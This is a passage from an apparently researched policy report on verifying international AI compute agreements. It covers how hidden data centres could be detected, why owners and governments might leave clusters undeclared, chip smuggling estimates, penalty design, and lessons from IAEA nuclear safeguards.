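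| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | 20,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 42 MW | 210 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 kW | 26 MW | 130 MW |
| Chips at Colossus 2 | 0.84 kW | 17 MW | 84 MW |

A hidden cluster of Huawei chips would therefore need two and a half times as much power as an equally capable cluster of the chips used at Colossus 2. If inspectors measure 26 megawatts but don't know the type of chip, the cluster's capacity could be anywhere from 12,000 to 31,000 H100-equivalents.

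Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that computation per watt in leading systems grew 1.34-fold a year, while Scher and Thiergart use 1.6-fold. Over three years, the site's power needs would fall from 130 megawatts to 54 at the slower rate and 32 at the faster one. They would fall below the 10-megawatt limit for satellite images after about nine years at the slower rate and five and a half at the faster one.

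If the rule applies to what a model can do rather than how many operations went into training it, the power signal shrinks much faster. Training methods improve threefold each year and chip efficiency improves 1.34-fold, so the power needed to reach a given capability falls to about a quarter each year. A model that takes 130 megawatts to train today would take about 8 megawatts in two years, if the training run lasts equally long.

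### Permits, supplier records and customs data

Builders of large data centres often have to report their plans to a local authority. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application can list the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. Epoch AI searches these files to confirm sites and sometimes to find them. Local law determines how small a site the files can reveal, and even an office with one emergency generator may need a permit. Some countries publish little, so inspectors there would have to ask the government for its files. A permit may also describe a building that was never finished, because plans change.

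Suppliers can provide similar evidence. A data centre needs transformers, generators and chillers, and foreign manufacturers can share their sales records without the host state's consent. But hospitals and factories buy the same equipment, so a purchase is only a reason to look more closely.

Chip sales records are more specific, but they tend to identify a chip's owner rather than the building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 78% of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect further tracing to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s at one site would draw 1,300 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, and would be very hard to miss, so if that many chips were hidden, they would almost certainly be spread across several sites.

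Customs data show how many chips enter a country, when, and who imports them. A sudden rise in imports beyond what declared sites need would justify a search, though a distributor may be building up stock. The exporting country can check its own records without help, but they don't cover chips made and used in the same country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests a system like Blue Lantern, under which the US State Department checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Banks could also report unusually large payments for AI hardware, since 20,000 H100s cost more than $600 million at 2025 prices.

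### What public searches have found

Two projects show how much AI compute outsiders can locate using public information. For the 2025 dataset, Pilz and colleagues used automated Google searches, existing lists and manual checks to find about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. They included systems that opened with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. They estimate that the dataset captured 10 to 20% of existing capacity and about half the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

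Epoch AI has since covered much more. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 16 September 2026, the project covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It listed 99 sites at the end of November, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

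The remaining 54% is not all hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and has only recently expanded much beyond the United States. It says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. The rise from 15% to 44% in ten months suggests that anyone with enough time could have found much of what was missing from the first list.

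But a treaty partner can't use these percentages to estimate how likely it is to find a secret site, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database before it looks at satellite images. In Mississippi, for example, analysts searched only Madison County, where the New York Times had reported that Amazon was building. They looked for cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew. Analysts do sometimes find sites they weren't looking for. A search for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby, but those companies weren't trying to hide.

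An owner who wants to keep a data centre secret would not announce it and would try to limit other evidence of it. A fairer test would give analysts images and grid records for a region, withhold press reports and company names, and then compare their findings with a complete list of the region's data centres. Even that test would measure only how well analysts find sites that nobody tried to hide.

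### Whistleblowers and interviews

Someone who works at a hidden data centre can report its address, which power meters and customs forms don't reliably reveal. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many electricians, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff who might also notice signs of a hidden site.

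The formula for spot checks on chips also applies to people. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of exposure is 94% for a project of 287 people, 39% for 50 people and 18% for 20. In practice, these chances are not independent, because shared loyalty or fear can keep a whole team silent. Baker and colleagues add that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the site.

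Rewards and protection can make people more likely to report undeclared data centres. Under a US programme for reporting securities fraud, informants receive 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. Large rewards can also attract mistaken or invented reports. Inspectors can quickly reject some of these by checking whether the site is already on the register.

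Interviews can work even if the employee doesn't want to report anything. Two technicians who have agreed on a false story may still give different accounts of where they worked last month or how many servers they installed. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed list so that employees don't reveal trade secrets.

An informant can contact a foreign government without the host state's approval. A formal programme needs the state's cooperation because it relies on regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, which make it hard for an employer to silence people. Neither method has a minimum site size, but smaller sites have fewer people who could talk.

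### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer systems without the host's consent. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies because they have decades of experience, and because states would be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from member states' intelligence services. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with stronger ones. If the United States and China signed an agreement, for example, a third country might expect each to watch the other closely.

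Intercepted network traffic reveals a limited amount because most of a training run's communication stays inside the cluster, and an eavesdropper outside sees only modest, irregular traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten also discuss instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from cooling and computing equipment. These have to be near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

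Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how small a data centre they could find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the agencies could probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the limit for public satellite images. An agency may refuse to reveal its source, making it hard for other countries to judge whether an alarm is false. A government that accuses a treaty partner on secret evidence may therefore fail to persuade anyone, even if it is right.

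### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site. Inspectors who get inside can see whether there are AI chips, so they can find even a single rack if they know which room to enter. However, they need other methods to locate the site, and the host state has to let them in.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections of undeclared sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. An AI agreement could use a similar rule when the evidence points to a district but not a specific building.

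False alarms do more harm at this stage than at earlier ones, because a fruitless visit may expose a bank's or an army's secrets and make the host less willing to accept the next one. Agreements therefore tend to limit the number of visits. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, now expired, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. A host may also refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself.

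### Why people and chip records come first

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information, supplier records and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because each either covers too little to verify any of their four claims in full or is one that a violator could clearly get around even if inspectors used it well. Their main methods for ruling out hidden clusters include whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence and the chain of custody for chips. For each main method, they could describe a plausible defence against every evasion they had identified.

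A violator could split training across sites that may each be too small for satellites or grid records to identify. The violator would still have to obtain the chips, and would probably need more people for the project. Hiding a building also takes extra contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it. Searching satellite images may therefore help even when it finds nothing, because it forces the violator to involve more people.

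The ranking is persuasive for satellite images, whose limits follow from the size of the equipment, but less so for the methods at the top. Baker and colleagues based it on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and they say it is unclear how effective any of the three people-based methods would be. Nobody has tested these methods against a government that is hiding a data centre. Chain of custody is weakest for chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search only for the older ones.

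### Combining weak signals

Combining several unreliable detection methods can make it likely that a hidden data centre is found. If satellite images, grid records, building permits and employees each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a site, the probability that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others.

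A second signal also removes false alarms. In the country with 2,000 suspicious buildings, inspectors could check which ones have a large, constant demand for power. If only 2% do, 40 remain, and at 18 inspections a year, visiting them all would take a little over two years. For false alarms, images and power records are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent. A refrigerated warehouse has both large cooling units and a steady load, so it would look suspicious on both measures. If 20% of the 2,000 buildings were like that, 400 would remain, and visiting them would take 22 years.

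Several detection methods can fail for the same reason. Grid records and permits both come from organisations that the host government can control. If it falsifies both, only images and employees are left in the example above, and the chance of detection falls from 76% to 51%. If the site is also too small to recognise from above, the chance falls to 30%, and it may be lower still because a small site has fewer employees. A treaty partner therefore gains more from adding foreign suppliers' records, which the host doesn't control, than from adding a third set of government files.

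Inspectors can use the overlap between two search methods to estimate how many sites both have missed. Suppose they find 80 undeclared sites from images and 50 from informants, with 40 on both lists. The images revealed 40 of the informants' 50 sites, or 80%. If they also revealed 80% of all undeclared sites, there are 100 in total, and 10 are on neither list. But if another 20 sites are too small to spot in images and have too few staff to produce an informant, both lists stay the same, and inspectors still estimate 100 when the true number is 120.

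## Why operators and governments leave clusters undeclared

Even an owner who expects inspectors to search may decide that staying off the register is worth the risk. Hiding a cluster pays when:

gain from hidden use + cost of declaring > chance of detection × loss if caught

The gain from hiding a cluster includes only what the owner could not get by declaring it. A company that could lawfully run the same job on a declared cluster gains nothing from hiding the job itself, while one that wants to exceed a training limit may gain a great deal. The burden of declaring includes paperwork, leaked secrets, delays and any later restrictions that reach only the clusters an authority knows about. The chance of detection is the owner's estimate, which may be wrong. The loss if caught includes fines, seized chips, cancelled contracts, prison sentences and the gain, if the owner has to give it up.

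Suppose hidden use of 19,000 H100s is worth $40 million a year to their owner, and declaring them would cost $20 million. Hiding them is then worth $60 million that year. If discovery would cost the owner $200 million, hiding pays as long as the chance of discovery that year is below 30%. A regulator can change the decision by improving searches, increasing penalties or making declaration cheaper.

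### Lessons from inspection games and tax returns

How hard the authority searches depends on how much hiding it expects. Economists call this an inspection game. Suppose a search costs the authority $1 million and always finds a hidden cluster, while a missed cluster does $20 million of harm. Searching is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 5% chance that the owner is hiding something. If nobody hid clusters, the authority would stop searching, and owners would then start hiding them. In the stable outcome, the authority searches 30% of the time and owners hide clusters 5% of the time.

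In this model, doubling the owner's loss to $400 million halves the search rate to 15%, which saves money on searches, but owners still hide clusters 5% of the time because the hiding rate depends only on the authority's costs. The authority can deter hiding by committing publicly to search 35% of the time, whatever it finds, because any owner with the costs above would then lose money by hiding. Such a commitment needs a protected budget, because a few years without finding a hidden cluster would tempt a finance ministry to cut it.

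Reports from a second source can raise the chance of detection at low cost, as they do in taxation. Tax authorities audit few people, but most employees declare their full pay because their employers report it too. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of their wages, against about 55% of income that nobody else reports.

For compute, a chip seller, landlord or electricity company can fill the employer's role. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054) would let federal agencies or participating states ask electricity and water suppliers about anything a data centre has to disclose. An operator who knows that the utility will report a 30-megawatt load has less reason to leave the site off the form.

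### Why companies stay off a register

Large cloud companies refused to report to the European database partly to protect trade secrets. Competitors can tell from a list of sites and chip counts how much a company can train and, if the list covers planned sites, how soon. Disclosure therefore harms the company even if it has broken no rule and nobody misuses the list.

Local opposition can cost an operator more than fines. S.5054 would require disclosures 180 days before a site opens, which would give neighbours time to object. If objections delayed a site with 19,000 H100s by six months, and each chip would have rented for $2 an hour, the operator would lose about $165 million in rent, more than four years of the bill's maximum fines. But opponents can often learn of a large site from planning applications, so registration would cause only part of the delay.

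Paperwork is a much smaller burden for a large company than for a small operator. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have taken each company about 330 hours a year, or $33,000 at $100 an hour. A university department with 24 chips may have nobody to do that work, and might not file the form even if it doesn't mean to hide anything.

An authority's use of a declaration can cost the owner more than making it. S.5054 would deny most AI data centres bonus depreciation, which King & Spalding describe as a tax break that lets a business deduct much of an asset's cost in its first year. If a company taxed at 21% could otherwise deduct the whole $600 million price of its chips at once, spreading the deduction evenly over five years would cost it about $17 million at 8% interest. An owner may also fear future rules, such as a cap on training or an order to move the chips, which would be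 easier to enforce against a declared cluster.

### Smuggled chips

Someone who holds chips in breach of export controls can't declare them to the exporting country without admitting to an offence or exposing a supplier. Selling these chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a Chinese company could list them on a domestic register without breaking Chinese law. But if Beijing shared that register with Washington, the entries could help American investigators close the supply route.

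In the largest known smuggling case, the US indicted a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two associates. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The FBI says the defendants staged bogus equipment to pass audits. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that US authorities arrested the owner of another technology company in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million.

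Epoch AI's estimate that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 combines two calculations. One starts from chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

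The other calculation starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might handle in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The main uncertainty about diversion is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. If all 282,000 chips did reach China, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at a rate of 10%.

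The American think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security) and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, have made similar estimates. Epoch AI converts them to the same unit:

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
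| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. ChinaTalk built its estimate on the one from CNAS, and Epoch AI's market calculation uses some of the same assumptions. The underlying evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

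Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries sometimes record the origin of goods differently.

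Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at its sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted but allows that none may have gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, says that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. It adds that its findings, drawn from six months of government records, almost certainly understate diversion.

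Smuggling can be profitable even when authorities catch a quarter of the chips. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys a chip for $30,000 and sells it for $45,000 gains $15,000. If a caught smuggler loses both the chip and the profit, a 25% chance of being caught creates an expected loss of 0.25 × $45,000, or $11,250, which is less than the gain. The authority would have to add a penalty of $15,000 for each chip it catches to remove the expected profit, or $60,000 if chips sell for twice the original price. Prison may matter more to the people involved, but investigators often discover a sale too late to seize the chips.

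### Testing a fine against the price of the chips

S.5054's top penalty of $100,000 a day sounds severe, and over a year it adds up to $36.5 million. The 19,000 H100s that 25 megawatts can run cost about $600 million, so the maximum fine is about 6% of their price. Other bills in the same Congress set very different rates:

| Bill and penalty | Per day | Per year | Share of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
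| S.4213, negligent violation | $20,000 | $7.3 million | 1.2% |
| S.5054, negligent violation | Up to $50,000 | $18.3 million | 3% |
| S.5054, knowing violation | Up to $100,000 | $36.5 million | 6% |
| GRID Act, minimum penalty | $1,000,000 | $365 million | 61% |

LegisLetter's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) gives the rate for S.4213, and Congress.wiki's *GRID Act* gives the rate for the GRID Act, a bill on data centres and their power supplies.

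An owner would also discount the fine by the chance of paying it. At a 25% chance of detection, S.5054's maximum fine has an expected cost of about $9 million a year. The fine would have to be $240 million, nearly seven times the maximum, to offset the $60 million that the owner in the first example gains by hiding. Even if the owner were sure to be fined, the maximum would add only 22 cents to the cost of each chip-hour, which an owner earning $2 per chip-hour could treat as an 11% tax on revenue.

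The maximum fine doesn't grow with the size of the site. A year of maximum fines would be 0.1% of the price of a cluster of a million H100s, which would cost about $31 billion. A fine per undeclared chip would work better. At $20 per chip per day, the owner of 19,000 H100s would owe $139 million a year, while a university with 24 chips would owe about $175,000.

S.5054's penalties may be adequate for collecting energy and water data, since most operators have little reason to risk $100,000 a day to conceal their water use. The calculation shows only that a government couldn't expect the same penalty to deter someone with a strong reason to keep an AI cluster off a register.

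### Military secrecy and the fear of attack

A government can exempt its own clusters by law. S.5054 doesn't apply to data centres that serve only the federal government, including the intelligence agencies, and officials could exempt information about shared sites to protect national security. These exemptions may cover a lot of compute. The US government approved a secret $9 billion package to help agencies such as the NSA and CIA acquire AI chips and infrastructure (OECD, *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026). Spent entirely on H100s at $31,000 each, that sum would buy about 290,000 of them. A domestic regulator can accept this gap, because its own government knows what the exempt clusters contain, but a treaty partner can't.

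Governments may also worry that declaring a cluster would help an enemy find and attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would rather sabotage a rival's AI project than let the rival gain overwhelming power or lose control of its AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might begin with espionage, then secretly damage a training run, launch cyberattacks on cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

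Hendrycks and colleagues think a state couldn't easily protect a large site. No existing defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Secrecy may therefore look cheaper than protection, especially for a site small enough to escape notice. It helps a government much less when the site is large enough for satellites to see.

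But Hendrycks and colleagues also give governments a reason to declare. A rival that can't tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots may attack both. Inspections would let the rival spare the harmless sites, so a government that isn't building a weapon makes its data centres safer by opening them. A government that is building one has the opposite incentive, so declarations would come mainly from the sites that worry a treaty partner least.

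Plan A, the US-China proposal, would deliberately make data centres vulnerable by placing some Chinese ones in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that exposed sites could encourage a first strike during a false alarm, because a government might use or seize what it expected to lose. Friedman also warns that inspectors could collect intelligence. Both risks give even a government that intends to comply a reason to leave clusters undeclared.

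### Plan A's hidden project

A government that uses compute secretly could gain a decisive lead over its rivals. No fine can outweigh that gain, so the AI Futures Project asks whether a hidden cluster could produce such a lead. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much compute as open research.

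The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make the rapid late stage of AI progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the slowdown for a two-hundredth of the compute would be:

6^(log₁₀ 200) = 6^2.3 ≈ 62

The covert project would need about 15 years to do work that took open research three months, or 4.5 to 30 years using the range for one tenfold cut. This extends an uncertain estimate well beyond the tenfold cut it describes, but it shows how the AI Futures Project can expect such a project to need more than a decade.

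The slowdown depends heavily on how many chips the project has. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With that many, the project would run 26 times slower, so the three months of work would take six and a half years.

The advantage of hiding chips also depends on how much compute everyone else has. A member of the team writes that 100,000 hidden chips would confer little advantage under Plan A but might matter under a complete halt, when nobody else was making progress. Plan A therefore lets declared compute grow but restricts new algorithms, which, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

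In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter doubts that a covert project would last long enough. They put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70%, at least in a world that had dismantled its chip factories, and expect most chips to break after about five years of use. A 10% chance of discovery each year would give a similar figure, 72%, over twelve years (1 − 0.9^12). A project that had to replace its chips would also risk detection with each purchase.

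The same commenter thinks neither government would try, because leaders frightened enough to sign such a treaty would fear the AI itself and expect to be bombed if their rival found out. Another participant replies that each side could still gain power by building an AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed. If both governments thought AI more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The first commenter answers that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

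The reply explains persuasively why leaders might be tempted to cheat, but it doesn't show that cheating is worth the risk of discovery. Leaders who fear AI have less to gain from a hidden project, and a credible threat of attack gives them more to lose if it is discovered. Neither the fear nor the threat does much to deter leaders who think their rival is already cheating, since staying honest could then mean defeat.

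A government may also hide chips as insurance against the agreement failing. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. Leaders who accept that figure could keep a reserve without intending to use it while the agreement holds. The reserve would still violate the treaty, and the other side could not tell whether it was insurance or a bid for dominance.

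### How scope changes the incentive

If a registry lists only large sites, owners can lawfully avoid it by building smaller ones. Under a 25-megawatt threshold, a company that builds two 20-megawatt sites has nothing to declare. It risks no penalty, so it will split its hardware whenever it would rather pay for a second site than disclose. The technical losses from splitting a training run matter only if the company wants to train one model across both sites.

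A rule that depends on a site's purpose also encourages relabelling. Under S.5054's 20% test for AI use, the owner of the $600 million of chips would keep a $17 million tax break if the official figure were 19%. It is harder to dispute whether the bill's disclosure rules apply, because they depend on power demand.

A territory-wide duty removes most of the benefit of splitting a cluster between buildings, because 19,000 chips count towards the same total however many buildings hold them. It also makes possessing unlisted chips an offence in itself. Inspectors who find a rack only need to look up its serial numbers, and don't have to prove what the chips computed or that two halls formed one cluster. Repair shops, resellers and buyers could make the same check, which would increase the chance of detection each time a chip changed hands.

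Requiring small owners to register means many more people can break the rule by accident. If 5,000 small owners had to register and 3% forgot, inspectors would have 150 offenders, of whom perhaps only a few would be hiding anything important. A heavy fixed fine would make some of the careless owners afraid to come forward late. A small late fee for honest mistakes, with a much larger penalty for deliberate concealment, would keep it cheaper to declare a cluster than to hide it.

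### Making it cheaper to declare

An amnesty is most useful for chips that owners would otherwise lose by declaring them. Suppose a company would have to give up 2,000 smuggled chips, worth $60 million, if it declared them. Hiding them carries a 25% chance of losing the chips and paying a $40 million fine, an expected loss of $25 million, so the company hides them. If an amnesty let the company keep the chips under monitoring for a $12 million fee, declaring would cost less than hiding.

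Amnesties also reward people who broke the law, and owners who expect another amnesty will wait for it. Limiting the offer to chips made before a fixed date would help, because factory records can show when a chip was made. The authority should also increase searches or penalties as soon as the offer ends. For smuggled chips in China, the US government would have to decide whether an accurate count was worth leaving those chips in place. It could pardon the current holders and still prosecute the smugglers, but holders might then refuse to say who had supplied them.

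The risk of losing access to new chips can be a stronger incentive than a fine for a country to keep its declarations accurate. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a US agreement with the United Arab Emirates that includes plans for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with security measures still under development. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, about 400 times S.5054's maximum annual fine.

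The offer works only while the buyer needs the seller. Egan warns that relying heavily on restrictions could encourage other countries to develop alternative suppliers, and China is already investing in its own. The offer is therefore more likely to persuade a Gulf state or a commercial cloud company than to persuade the government that a US treaty partner would most want to check.

Confidentiality makes declaring clusters less risky for companies, but letting only inspectors see the details wouldn't satisfy a government that regards the inspectors as spies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine code on site and report only whether a project complied with the rules, though they call this speculative. The inspected government and the inspecting one would both have to trust the system first.

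Rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of detection and make it expensive for owners to keep employees quiet. If an informant received 10% of a $36.5 million fine, the reward would be $3.65 million. Any one of 50 employees could report the cluster, so an owner who wanted to match the reward would have to pay all of them, for a total of about $180 million, or five times the fine. A larger fine would increase both the reward and the cost of matching it.

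Rewards for informants are much less effective against a government that hides its own cluster. The government won't fine itself to pay them, and it can treat disclosure as treason. Another country could offer money and asylum, but an employee would have to weigh that offer against the danger to relatives left behind.

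## Why compute is harder to bound than fissile material

Governments have tried to hide nuclear programmes for decades, and their attempts have shown what different inspection schemes miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. It first inspected listed facilities, then extended its checks to all the nuclear material in a country, and only later gained the powers to look for undeclared material. AI chips resemble uranium and plutonium in some ways, but the quantity that matters changes from year to year.

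### From listed items to whole countries

The IAEA's first inspection rules, from 1961, covered small reactors and their fuel. A broader set, INFCIRC/66, followed in 1965 and later covered fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes agreements of this kind as item-specific. A country that imported a reactor accepted inspections of that reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produced, but could legally build a second reactor next door and keep inspectors out.

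INFCIRC/66 also exempted small holdings, much as AI proposals exempt small clusters. Under the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a country could exempt a total of up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. It could also exempt material from reactors below 3 megawatts of heat, up to a national total of 6 megawatts. MIRI's draft agreement exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, with no limit on how many such clusters a country has. A national cap would close that gap, but enforcing it would require counting the exempt chips.

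The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, widened the scope of inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material, wherever it was. The IAEA published the model agreement for these inspections, INFCIRC/153, in 1972. This agreement is the nuclear counterpart of a jurisdiction-wide account of compute.

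The IAEA was now formally required to make sure that each country had declared everything, but its inspectors kept visiting declared facilities. Carlson and colleagues explain that the IAEA saw no way to detect a programme with no links to declared sites, and that governments would not tolerate inspectors searching their territory for secret plants. The IAEA assumed that a cheating government would take material from a declared facility or process undeclared material there, and that inspectors would notice.

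### How inspectors count plutonium

Inspectors look for missing material by keeping accounts. They divide a facility into areas, measure what enters and leaves each one, and compare the result with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The balance for a country's chips works the same way. The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material should cause alarm by what someone could make with it. A significant quantity is the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for manufacturing losses.

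Inspectors also aim to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within three months for material still inside used fuel, because a government would first have to extract it. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal on 30 July 2025, when a check of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue.

Accounts become less useful at very large plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The possible error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues confirm that at the largest plants accounts alone can't reveal the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras.

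### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections of all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors had no hard information about the rest. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspections uncovered a weapons programme with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay, who had both served on the inspection teams, valued the programme at $5 billion to $10 billion in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

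Iraq designed its main plant, at Tarmiya, to enrich uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Intelligence agencies and outside experts had not expected anyone to revive it, and export controls did not cover the equipment. Eight of the 70 planned machines were running when the war began. At full output, Tarmiya could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

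The accounts at Tuwaitha could not have revealed Tarmiya because Tarmiya's uranium had never been recorded in them. When inspectors returned in May 1991, they quickly found most of the material they had been monitoring before the war. In July, Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, about 40 times the IAEA's significant quantity for that material. Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser.

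Several kinds of evidence exposed the programme. Iraq said Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but its power supply was far too large for one. A defector described the magnet project, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove after the trucks and photographed the equipment on them. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes nine days later.

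An authority looking for hidden data centres could use much the same evidence. Tarmiya's own substation was rated at 175 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 112,000 H100s. But the UN Security Council imposed the inspections in Iraq on a defeated country, and few governments would voluntarily give inspectors the same powers. Iraq also shows the danger of watching only familiar technology. A chip account that followed only Nvidia's products would miss processors from a new manufacturer.

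### North Korea's missing plutonium

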